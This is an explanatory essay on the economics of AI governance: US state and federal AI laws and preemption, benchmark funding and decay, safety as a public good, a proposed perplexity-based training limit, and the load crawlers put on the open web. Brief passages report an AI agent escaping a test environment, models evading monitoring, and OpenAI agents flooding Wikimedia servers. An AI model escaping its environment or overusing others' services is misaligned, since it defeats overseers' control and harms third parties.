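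Other state rules can be followed in one state without changing what a company does elsewhere. Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law passed in 2026, requires employers that announce mass layoffs to tell the state's Labor Department whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI. An employer can add that disclosure to its Connecticut form alone. California's labelling law is in between, because a platform could show labels only to users in the state.

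The effect also fails when rules conflict. If one state made developers publish test results that another made them keep secret, no single version could satisfy both.

A strict state rule can spread across the country even if it leaves the country worse off. If the rule is worth 1 to California and 1 to everyone else, the country gains 2 at a cost of 3, but the developer still adopts it everywhere because a separate version would cost 5. People in the other states can then fairly complain that a legislature they did not elect has decided for them. If the rule is instead worth 6 to everyone else, they are free riding on California's work.

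### Did California and New York converge?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a good test of whether states will settle on common rules on their own. New York's bill and California's SB 53 differed in scope, structure and enforcement as they moved through their legislatures, which raised fears of a patchwork, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the version she signed on 27 March 2026 as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's law.

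In one change, New York began using revenue instead of computing power used to decide which firms count as "large" developers with extra duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says this should make it easier to comply in several states. Illinois lawmakers passed a third bill of this kind, SB 315, in May 2026. The comparison below draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

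| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations in training | Same | Same |
| Public safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
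| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yes |

Most of these differences are easy to handle. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three deadlines, and one that passes an Illinois audit breaks no rule in California. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the remaining differences between the first two laws "minor but meaningful" and put more weight on how far the laws agree. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts following the same approach.

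The states may not have converged on their own. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump had ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, and a law that matched California's was easier to defend against the charge that states were creating a patchwork. Industry pressure can't fully explain Hochul's changes, since Transformer's sources said they went further than New York's own technology lobby had asked. She may simply have wanted the benefits of a shared rulebook. Because the case involves one governor with several plausible motives, it shows that states can converge within months, but not that they would do so without a threat from Washington.

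States have not converged on everything. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Laws about how employers, schools and shops use AI cover far more situations than laws about training very large models, so legislators have less reason to settle on the same text.

### From a moratorium to a floor

Preemption proposals in Congress have become narrower with each attempt:

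| Proposal | State laws it would displace | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years, or five in a failed compromise |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No end date |
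| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision | Laws on the July subjects, unless they are more protective than the federal rule | Full text not yet published |

The moratorium was part of a large budget bill. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The president then tried to act without Congress. In November 2025, he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. On 11 December, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws the part of a federal broadband programme's money that does not pay for building networks.

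An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move since the order, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that six months later, despite the order, states were increasingly passing such laws. By then, the White House had gone back to Congress with a March 2026 legislative framework seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard".

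OpenAI proposed a different bargain on 2 June 2026. Under its "reverse federalism", as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it, Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then preempt the states. This would treat state drafting as the public good that it is, but would also end that drafting once Congress had copied the rules.

Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published their draft Great American AI Act the same week. Its rules for developers closely followed the state laws, including California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, the act would have left in place general laws, the right to sue for damages and laws on the use of AI. But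 the Future of Privacy Forum points out that many laws do not separate use from development. A rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived, but a rule requiring companies to train their chatbots differently might not have.

Opponents of the preemption disagreed about the rest of the draft. Sacha Haworth of the campaign group Tech Oversight Project strongly opposed the whole bill and told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but judged that, as written, its preemption made it worse than nothing.

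The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It limited preemption to the three subjects the bill regulates and left states free to protect children, privacy and consumers. This narrower scope won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June version, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Rep. Trahan's office. The same revision removed the three-year limit, which made the preemption permanent.

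The bill, which Rep. Trahan's office (2026) published, would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. The sponsors presumably used "new" to mean duties beyond the federal ones. The same office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, and SB 53 was already in force. The wording left room for dispute, because "new" could also mean that the clause spares existing laws such as SB 53.

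On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary that changed the federal rule from a ceiling, which would displace stricter state laws, to a floor, which would let states keep them. If the federal rule allowed 15 days for reporting, as the June draft did, a floor would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline.

The bill will expire when a new Congress meets in January unless it passes first, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no progress beyond referral to committees by September. If it expires, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. The Senate might also choose a different form of preemption. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that three senators, including the Republican leader, were negotiating a bill in September that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.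 They had not published a text.

### What would a single rulebook save?

The best-known figure comes from CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, who estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of this, or 94%, to come from additional tax revenue due to faster AI adoption.

Federal taxes take roughly 17 cents of each dollar the economy produces, so $561 billion in revenue would require about $3.3 trillion in extra output, close to 1% of everything the United States is likely to produce over the decade. Such a gain is conceivable if AI raises productivity a great deal and state laws noticeably slow its adoption. But CCIA assumed both effects, and its total depends heavily on the second. If state laws slow adoption half as much as CCIA assumes, and revenue falls in proportion,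 the total benefit is about $320 billion. If they slow it a tenth as much, the benefit is about $95 billion.

The number of state AI laws is also a poor measure of the burden on developers. Virginia passed an act in 2026 that directs a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors. It counts as one law, just as SB 53 does, but it costs developers nothing.

Neither figure measures what firms spend on following several sets of rules, and no independent estimate of that cost appears to exist. A rough calculation suggests that the burden depends mostly on the size of the firm. If each additional state law on advanced models required a developer to employ five more people at $300,000 each, it would cost $1.5 million a year. Three such laws would cost $4.5 million, and fifty would cost $75 million. The FRONTIER Act's top category covers developers that have spent at least $10 billion on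 AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Fifty different laws would add around 2% to that spending, and three similar laws would add hardly anything.

Complying with many state laws could be much harder for a small company, because small firms generally have fewer sales over which to spread a fixed cost. If a hypothetical company with $2 million in annual revenue sells hiring software in ten states and spends $50,000 a year on legal advice for each, compliance takes a quarter of its revenue.

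The FRONTIER Act would do little for that company. It would displace state laws on catastrophic risk, where the states already largely agree and the affected firms are rich, but not the laws on hiring, consumer protection and privacy, which are more likely to differ between states and to affect small firms. Even the July version would leave in place the duty in Connecticut's SB 5 to report AI-related layoffs, because that duty falls on employers. A broader ceiling could save small firms more money, but the Senate has already rejected a broad one by 99 votes to 1.

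### Scale against experiment

The case for one rulebook is strongest where the danger is national. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon in Nevada would threaten people in every other state. Fifty state agencies would struggle to hire enough experts to judge such a model, while one federal agency could examine it for everyone. The FRONTIER Act would also create powers that no state could use as effectively. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model nationwide for up to 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying a suspension could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

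These are good reasons for a federal law, but Congress could create the same agency and powers with a floor. The case for a ceiling depends on what states would do above the federal minimum. With a floor, any large state could adopt a stricter rule, and if developers found it cheaper to follow that rule everywhere, the state would again be setting national policy. Developers would also have to watch fifty legislatures. CCIA's members might reasonably ask what they had gained in return for accepting federal audits.

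Defenders of state AI laws reply that nobody yet knows which rules work, and that several legislatures will find out sooner than one. In November 2025, Rep. Matsui's office (2025) cited Utah, which passed a law on disclosing generative AI use in 2024 and updated it a year later to address mental health chatbots. Congress has not moved as quickly, and the June draft took many of its rules for advanced models from state laws that it would have displaced.

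A ceiling does more harm as its rule ages. Suppose a uniform rule saves firms 4 units a year, while the harm from being unable to improve it is 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second and so on. The country gains 3, 2 and 1 in the first three years, breaks even in the fourth and loses after that. By the end of the seventh year, the losses cancel the earlier gains. A three-year limit like the one in the June draft would keep the gains and avoid the losses, though firms would have less reason to build their procedures around a rule that might soon lapse.

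The July bill shows how a rule might become outdated. It applies only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A new Commerce official could raise that threshold but, according to the sponsors' summary, could not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a dangerous model may one day fall below the threshold, and the federal duties would not cover its developer. Because the ceiling applied to incidents involving any AI model, a state could not have required that developer to report the theft of its model either.

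A federal floor would let states fill that gap, but courts would then have to decide whether a state law was more protective than the federal one. That is easy when one law sets a deadline of 72 hours and the other sets 15 days. It is harder when the state requires an annual audit by a firm it trusts and the federal law requires continuous assessment by a federally licensed firm. Developers might have to prepare for both until a court ruled.

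## Who pays for the tests that compare AI models

The American bills identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do. Testing a model's abilities requires a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A hard benchmark is expensive to make because experts have to write the tasks, agree on the right answers and check each other's work. Anyone who has the finished file can copy it for almost nothing.

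A benchmark is also more useful when more developers use it, because a score means little on its own. If ten developers report results on the same test, a customer can compare 45 pairs of models. If five use one test and five use another, the customer can compare only 20. A good benchmark is therefore both a public good and a network good, but unlike a protocol, it becomes less informative with repeated use.

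### How a test wears out

The newsletter Understanding AI describes the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When researchers published it in 2020, the best language model scored 43.9%, while random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. The best models had come too close to that limit for the test to distinguish between them.

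Tests also become less useful when their questions leak. Developers train models on text from the web, which often includes published test questions and their answers. A model may then recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Researchers call this contamination. A developer can get a similar effect without a leak by training a model on many questions in the same style.

ARC-AGI-3 lasted a much shorter time than MMLU. It consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover without instructions. When the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%.

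That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, below the 79% that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Which model looked better depended on the setup, so developers have to agree on how to run a test as well as which test to use.

A test is harder to fund when it stays useful for less time. Suppose a $6 million test suite is worth $1 million a year to each of ten firms. The firms gain $50 million if it stays useful for five years, but less than $7 million if it lasts eight months. That is barely more than the suite cost, and somebody then has to raise another $6 million to replace it.

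### The benchmark ceiling

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out a formal model of this decay. They write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε / B

where q is the model's true quality, which nobody can observe directly. ξ is systematic error, such as inflation from leaked answers, and ε is random error. B is the benchmark's validity, meaning its power to tell the best models apart. If B falls by half, the random error in every score doubles.

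A test question is most useful for comparing the best models when its difficulty matches their ability, and it becomes less useful the more its answer has leaked. Suppose two leading models both correctly answer the easiest 90 questions on a 100-question test. Of the other ten, one model gets four right and the other gets six, a gap that could easily be luck. If the answers to five of those ten have leaked, only the other five questions still allow a fair comparison.

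New questions have to be about as hard as the best models can manage, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises faster and faster with difficulty. Ten thousand ordinary question writers can't replace a hundred exceptional ones, because most of their questions will be too easy.

The paper's argument about funding depends on an "appropriability parameter", α, which is the fraction of a benchmark's value to society that its producer can keep. If V is the value to society and C is the cost, the best level of investment for society maximises V − C. A private producer instead maximises αV − C and, because α is less than 1, invests too little.

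For example, suppose that spending I million dollars on a benchmark creates 12√I million dollars of value for society. The best amount to spend is $36 million, which creates $72 million of value. A producer who keeps a third of the value would spend only $4 million and create $24 million. One who keeps half would spend $9 million and create $36 million. In this example, spending is proportional to the square of the share the producer keeps (α), so a modest increase in that share raises spending a lot.

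The underinvestment result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Esposito and Zhang assume that α lies between 0 and 1, that extra validity brings diminishing returns and that extra investment costs more and more. They do not estimate α and leave that to future research. It probably varies a lot, since an academic who publishes a test may keep almost none of its value, while a company that sells testing could keep a good deal.

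The basic model also assumes that a producer wants the same thing as society, only less strongly. An AI developer may instead want a test that makes its own models look good. In an extension, Esposito and Zhang let firms spend money to influence which questions count. They conclude that firms will spend more on this when more depends on the scores. The market could then produce too few independent tests and too many that favor particular developers' models.

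micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work, supplied researchers with data on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. These professionals earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after the researchers adjusted for field, credentials and experience.

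This supports the assumption that harder questions need scarcer and more expensive experts. It doesn't show that anyone underinvests in benchmarks, and much of the work in the data may be unrelated to writing benchmarks. The data also come from a single company that makes its money supplying such experts.

### Chip makers, donors and developers

Organisations have found several ways to pay for tests and testing tools despite these problems:

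| Test or tool | Who pays | What the payer gets | What others get free |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf | Members of MLCommons, including chip and cloud companies | A say in the tests and reviewed results | Test software and published results |
| ARC-AGI | Donors | Progress on a problem they care about | Sample tasks and verified scores |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI, for the first 300 problems | Ownership of the problems | Published scores and a few samples |
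| Inspect | British taxpayers | Better testing of AI risks | All of the software |

MLPerf measures how fast a computer system trains or runs a standard AI model. Engineers from Google, Baidu and several American universities started it in 2018, and the non-profit consortium MLCommons has run it since 2020. Its members, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google, write the tests together. Before publication, companies review the results of others in the same round of testing. Anyone can download the software and run it, but companies can't present a result as official unless it has passed this review.

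That review is a selective incentive. A customer about to spend millions on chips wants figures that the seller's competitors have checked, so a chip maker can recover its dues through sales. In the model, the club raises α.

MLPerf also avoids some of the problems that make other benchmarks less useful over time. It measures speed, so it has no answers to leak and no maximum score, though companies can still tune their systems to the tasks. When an AI model in the tests becomes dated, members replace it with a newer one. MLPerf's main weakness is that companies choose which tests to enter, so a chip maker can skip those it expects to lose.

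MLCommons has also applied its approach to safety with AILuminate, a test released in December 2024. It checks how chatbots respond to requests in twelve areas of possible harm, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps half of the test's about 24,000 prompts hidden so that developers can't prepare for them.

A donor does not need to recover the money, so a low α matters less. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first ARC test in 2019. In 2024, he and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million for progress on the test. Winners had to publish their code, so the prize money also paid for a second public good. The prize also drew attention to the test, which gave developers a reason to report scores on it. But donors have to keep paying, because the test needed a second version in 2025 and a third in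 2026.

FrontierMath shows the risk of letting an AI developer fund a test. The research group Epoch AI published this collection of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

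Some of the mathematicians said they hadn't known who was paying. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the first 300 problems, had seen most of the solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train its models on them. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with the contributors and arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power in its own test, and that the two tests used different versions of the model and different sets of problems.

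No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders had no way to check, and other developers had reason to doubt a test that their rival owned. OpenAI may well have funded test problems that nobody else would have paid for. Telling the contributors at the start would easily have avoided the disclosure issue. Access is harder to settle, because a developer that pays for difficult problems will usually want to use them to study its own models.

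Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the questions in current use secret while publishing how the institution works: who governs it, who writes the questions, how it checks for leaks and when it retires old material. A secret benchmark lasts longer but loses some of the advantages of a public good. Outsiders can't run a hidden test, so someone has to run it for them, and each run takes staff and computing time.

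### Free software from the British government

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a task force that had £100 million of public money. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests advanced models, some before release, by agreement with the companies that make them.

In May 2024, the institute released its testing software, Inspect, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Inspect divides a test into a set of questions, a procedure for putting them to a model and a method of marking the answers. A researcher who writes a test in this form can run it on models from many companies, much as one MCP server works with many AI applications.

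Inspect is a network good too. Each test someone writes for it becomes available to all other users, and outside researchers have contributed many. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had its own software for the same purpose but decided to move to Inspect. The software also stays useful longer than the tests, because it contains no answers for a model to memorise.

Britain's institute needed something like Inspect for its own tests anyway, and giving away a finished program costs little more than keeping it secret. This helps explain why Britain pays for Inspect by itself, which looks generous by Olson's rule. Britain produces about 3% of the world's output. If it received 3% of the benefit from Inspect and the software cost £5 million a year, Britain would come out ahead only if Inspect were worth more than about £170 million a year to the world.

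The argument that benchmarks are public goods supports state funding. Esposito and Zhang want publicly funded institutes to produce and maintain tests, with laws protecting the institutes from the companies they evaluate. The British institute does not depend on those companies for money, but it relies on them for early access to models. It also depends on ministers. When the government changed the institute's name, it announced a stronger focus on crime and national security and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

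### Ten members and one test

Governments can share these costs. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members at the time were the European Union, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Each member pays for its own staff, which keeps the arrangement simple but lets members with small budgets contribute little.

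In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, performance in several languages and whether it invented facts missing from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. This was useful to learn early because countries that get different results from the same model can't rely on each other's tests. A second exercise focused on languages. A third, in July 2025, examined AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or could carry out cyberattacks.

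Joint testing saves the most when members have different strengths. A Japanese institute can write and check questions in Japanese better than a British one, and every member can then use them. The case for joint testing is weaker when the tests are secret, such as those that check whether a model can help with biological weapons, because a member may not want to share the questions even with allies.

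In December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety", which the British institute had dropped from its own name in February and the American one in June. The change probably made it easier for the United States to stay, since its government had become hostile to talk of AI safety. The name also describes the network's joint tests more accurately, because members have agreed on ways to measure models but have made no agreement to stop any company from releasing one.

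### Is AI safety a global public good?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) compares AI safety with a stable climate and a low risk of world war, which benefit people everywhere whether or not they contributed. A developer pays for its own precautions but cannot charge the rest of the world for the harm those precautions prevent, so companies and countries are tempted to free ride.

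They add that a powerful state, like the large member in Olson's account, might pay for safety on its own because it has so much to lose. It could, for example, set and enforce standards that mainly serve its own interests but also protect other countries. They warn that states acting separately might still speed up a race with one another.

The argument is strongest for research. If one team publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every developer can use it, and a single good result may be enough. Governments and donors can pay for this kind of work as they pay for Inspect.

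Some safety research is harder to share because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, it may also make models more capable or need very capable models to begin with. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training on human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's wishes, and it later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. A government may therefore not be able to share safety methods with a rival country and still keep its lead in AI.

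Safe conduct is a different kind of good, because nobody can copy another firm's caution. Suppose four careful developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, while a fifth, careless one has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 5.4%. Halving the risk from all four careful developers lowers that only to 5.2%, while halving the risk from the careless one lowers it to 2.9%.

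Conduct is thus close to a weakest-link good, but the incentives are worse than in Hirshleifer's example of a wall. A firm that leaves a gap in a wall gains little apart from the money it saves, whereas a careless AI developer may gain customers by releasing its model first, while others bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. An assurance that everyone else will be careful won't change that developer's behaviour, and could even make cutting corners more profitable.

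The least careful developer does not always decide the outcome. Its carelessness matters less if its models are far weaker than the others', and shared defences such as better computer security can limit the damage it does.

Calling safety a public good could also make it less clear who is responsible for the risks. Blomquist and colleagues stress that broad cooperation must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and the states that host them. Economists usually recommend subsidies for a public good such as basic research, but taxes, liability or regulation for pollution. Unsafe conduct is more like pollution, since an identifiable company creates the risk. Asking every country to pay for AI safety on equal terms would make people in countries with no advanced AI industry pay for dangers that others create.

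### The perplexity yardstick

Agreeing to slow down is a form of safe conduct, and it requires a way to check that everyone has slowed down. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a check that uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

To calculate a language model's loss, or log-perplexity, researchers give the model text it hasn't seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is that probability, so better prediction means a lower loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

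*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expected further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed that developers commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

On 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's argument that cautious developers fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. By its own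 account, it had accepted a competitive disadvantage to take a precaution that also protected others.

Publishing the loss figures was a smaller contribution of the same kind. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

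Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The table combines figures from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
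| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models with published weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall. If the most advanced closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

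Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the loss figure look worse. Until now, they have had every reason to measure loss accurately, because it helps them plan their training. Once a limit applies, a developer close to it would benefit from reporting a loss higher than the true one, whereas ordinary benchmarks tempt developers to make a model look better than it is. Both are examples of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

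Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but would have infinite perplexity on any text that contains one. A subtler version would be harder to notice. If a developer trained its model to give a probability of one in a billion to just one correct token in every thousand, the average loss would rise by about 0.02. That would move a model across the whole of Pachocki's range, from 0.68 to 0.70, but hardly affect its usefulness.

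Even honestly reported figures may not be comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company's software divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other's into 150, the models' losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character of a shared text would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare such a text.

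Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also keep finding better ways to pretrain models and save them for later. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused improvements could produce a sudden jump in capability if the limit loosened or one company broke it.

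Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because it would gain time and developers could improve the standard later. Kaplan would also keep loss as a measure, but he suggests tracking it alongside models' overall capability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game at once than one, but the extra ones are harder to define, and tests of overall capability become less useful over time, as MMLU did.

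OpenAI did not name anyone to check the results in either post. Larsen and colleagues say the limit would need competent auditors who could read a company's training programs and data and try to draw out hidden abilities. Developers have so far let government institutes test unreleased models only by agreement, and inspecting the training itself would require much deeper access.

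## The open web as a shared source of training data

Much of the data used to train AI models came from web pages that anyone could read, though auditors have rarely seen the data itself. Developers built the first large language models mostly from such pages and at first paid nobody for them. Copying a page leaves it available to everyone else, but fetching it uses the host's servers. Chatbots may also reduce the incentive to publish, because people who get an answer from a chatbot may not visit the page it came from. The open web is therefore partly a public good and partly a common-pool resource, which heavy use degrades.

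### From web page to training text

Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies part of the web about once a month and gives the copies away. The American entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 for researchers who could not afford to collect so many pages themselves. Its crawler, CCBot, is a program that fetches pages and follows their links. It can't visit every page, so it gives priority to sites only a few links away from the rest of the web. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, CCBot fetched 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts between 6 and 19 November.

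The main files preserve each page as the server sent it, including the code, and take up about 97 terabytes when compressed. A plain-text version takes up less than 7 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive. Developers then discard most of the text. In 2019, Google built a training set called C4 from a single month's crawl, keeping only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and removing repeated passages and any page that contained a word on a list of obscenities. Newer filters use AI. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) describes how the company Hugging Face had a language model grade half a million snippets for educational quality, then trained a simpler program to grade hundreds of millions more in the same way.

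The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) found that at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 used filtered Common Crawl data. For GPT-3, released in 2020, Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the text OpenAI gathered but only 60% of the text used in training, because OpenAI repeated text from sources it considered better.

Common Crawl has about 18 staff, and its main sponsor is the Elbaz family's foundation. Amazon stores the files for free, which presumably attracts customers who rent its computers to process them. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, calculated in its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) that over 60% of donated funds in 2024 came from donors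 with close ties to AI companies or data brokers. Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, had called such gifts a small fraction of its needs in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). The alliance counted a foundation linked to Google's former chief executive, which may explain part of the difference. On either account, developers have paid very little for something they would otherwise have had to build.

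A shared crawl can also reduce the load on websites' servers. If ten developers each copy a site, its servers deliver every page ten times, but if all ten download Common Crawl's copy, the servers deliver each page once. The largest developers still run their own crawlers, partly to get newer pages.

### The load on Wikipedia

Wikipedia and its sister projects show how crawling strains a host. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) describes a surge in demand since early 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. The bandwidth used to download such files rose by 50% in little more than a year, mainly because of bots, according to The Star's *How AI scraper bots are putting Wikipedia under strain* (2025).

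Bots cost more to serve than people do. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, keeps copies of popular pages in five caching centres around the world. Most people read popular pages, which can be served from a nearby centre. Bots also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from one of two main data centres. In a presentation to internet engineers, Wikimedia reported that bots made up 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. A bot's page view was thus about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

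AI agents have added to the load. In October 2026, the foundation said that OpenAI's agents had sent millions of requests to its servers and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, its free database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that this traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out. The foundation did not claim that the agents alone had caused the outage. Its donors paid for the servers and for the staff who traced the traffic.

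### Fewer visits and fewer answers

AI systems can also reduce visits to websites. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. They clicked a source cited in the summary 1% of the time. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and Google may show them mostly for questions that need no further reading.

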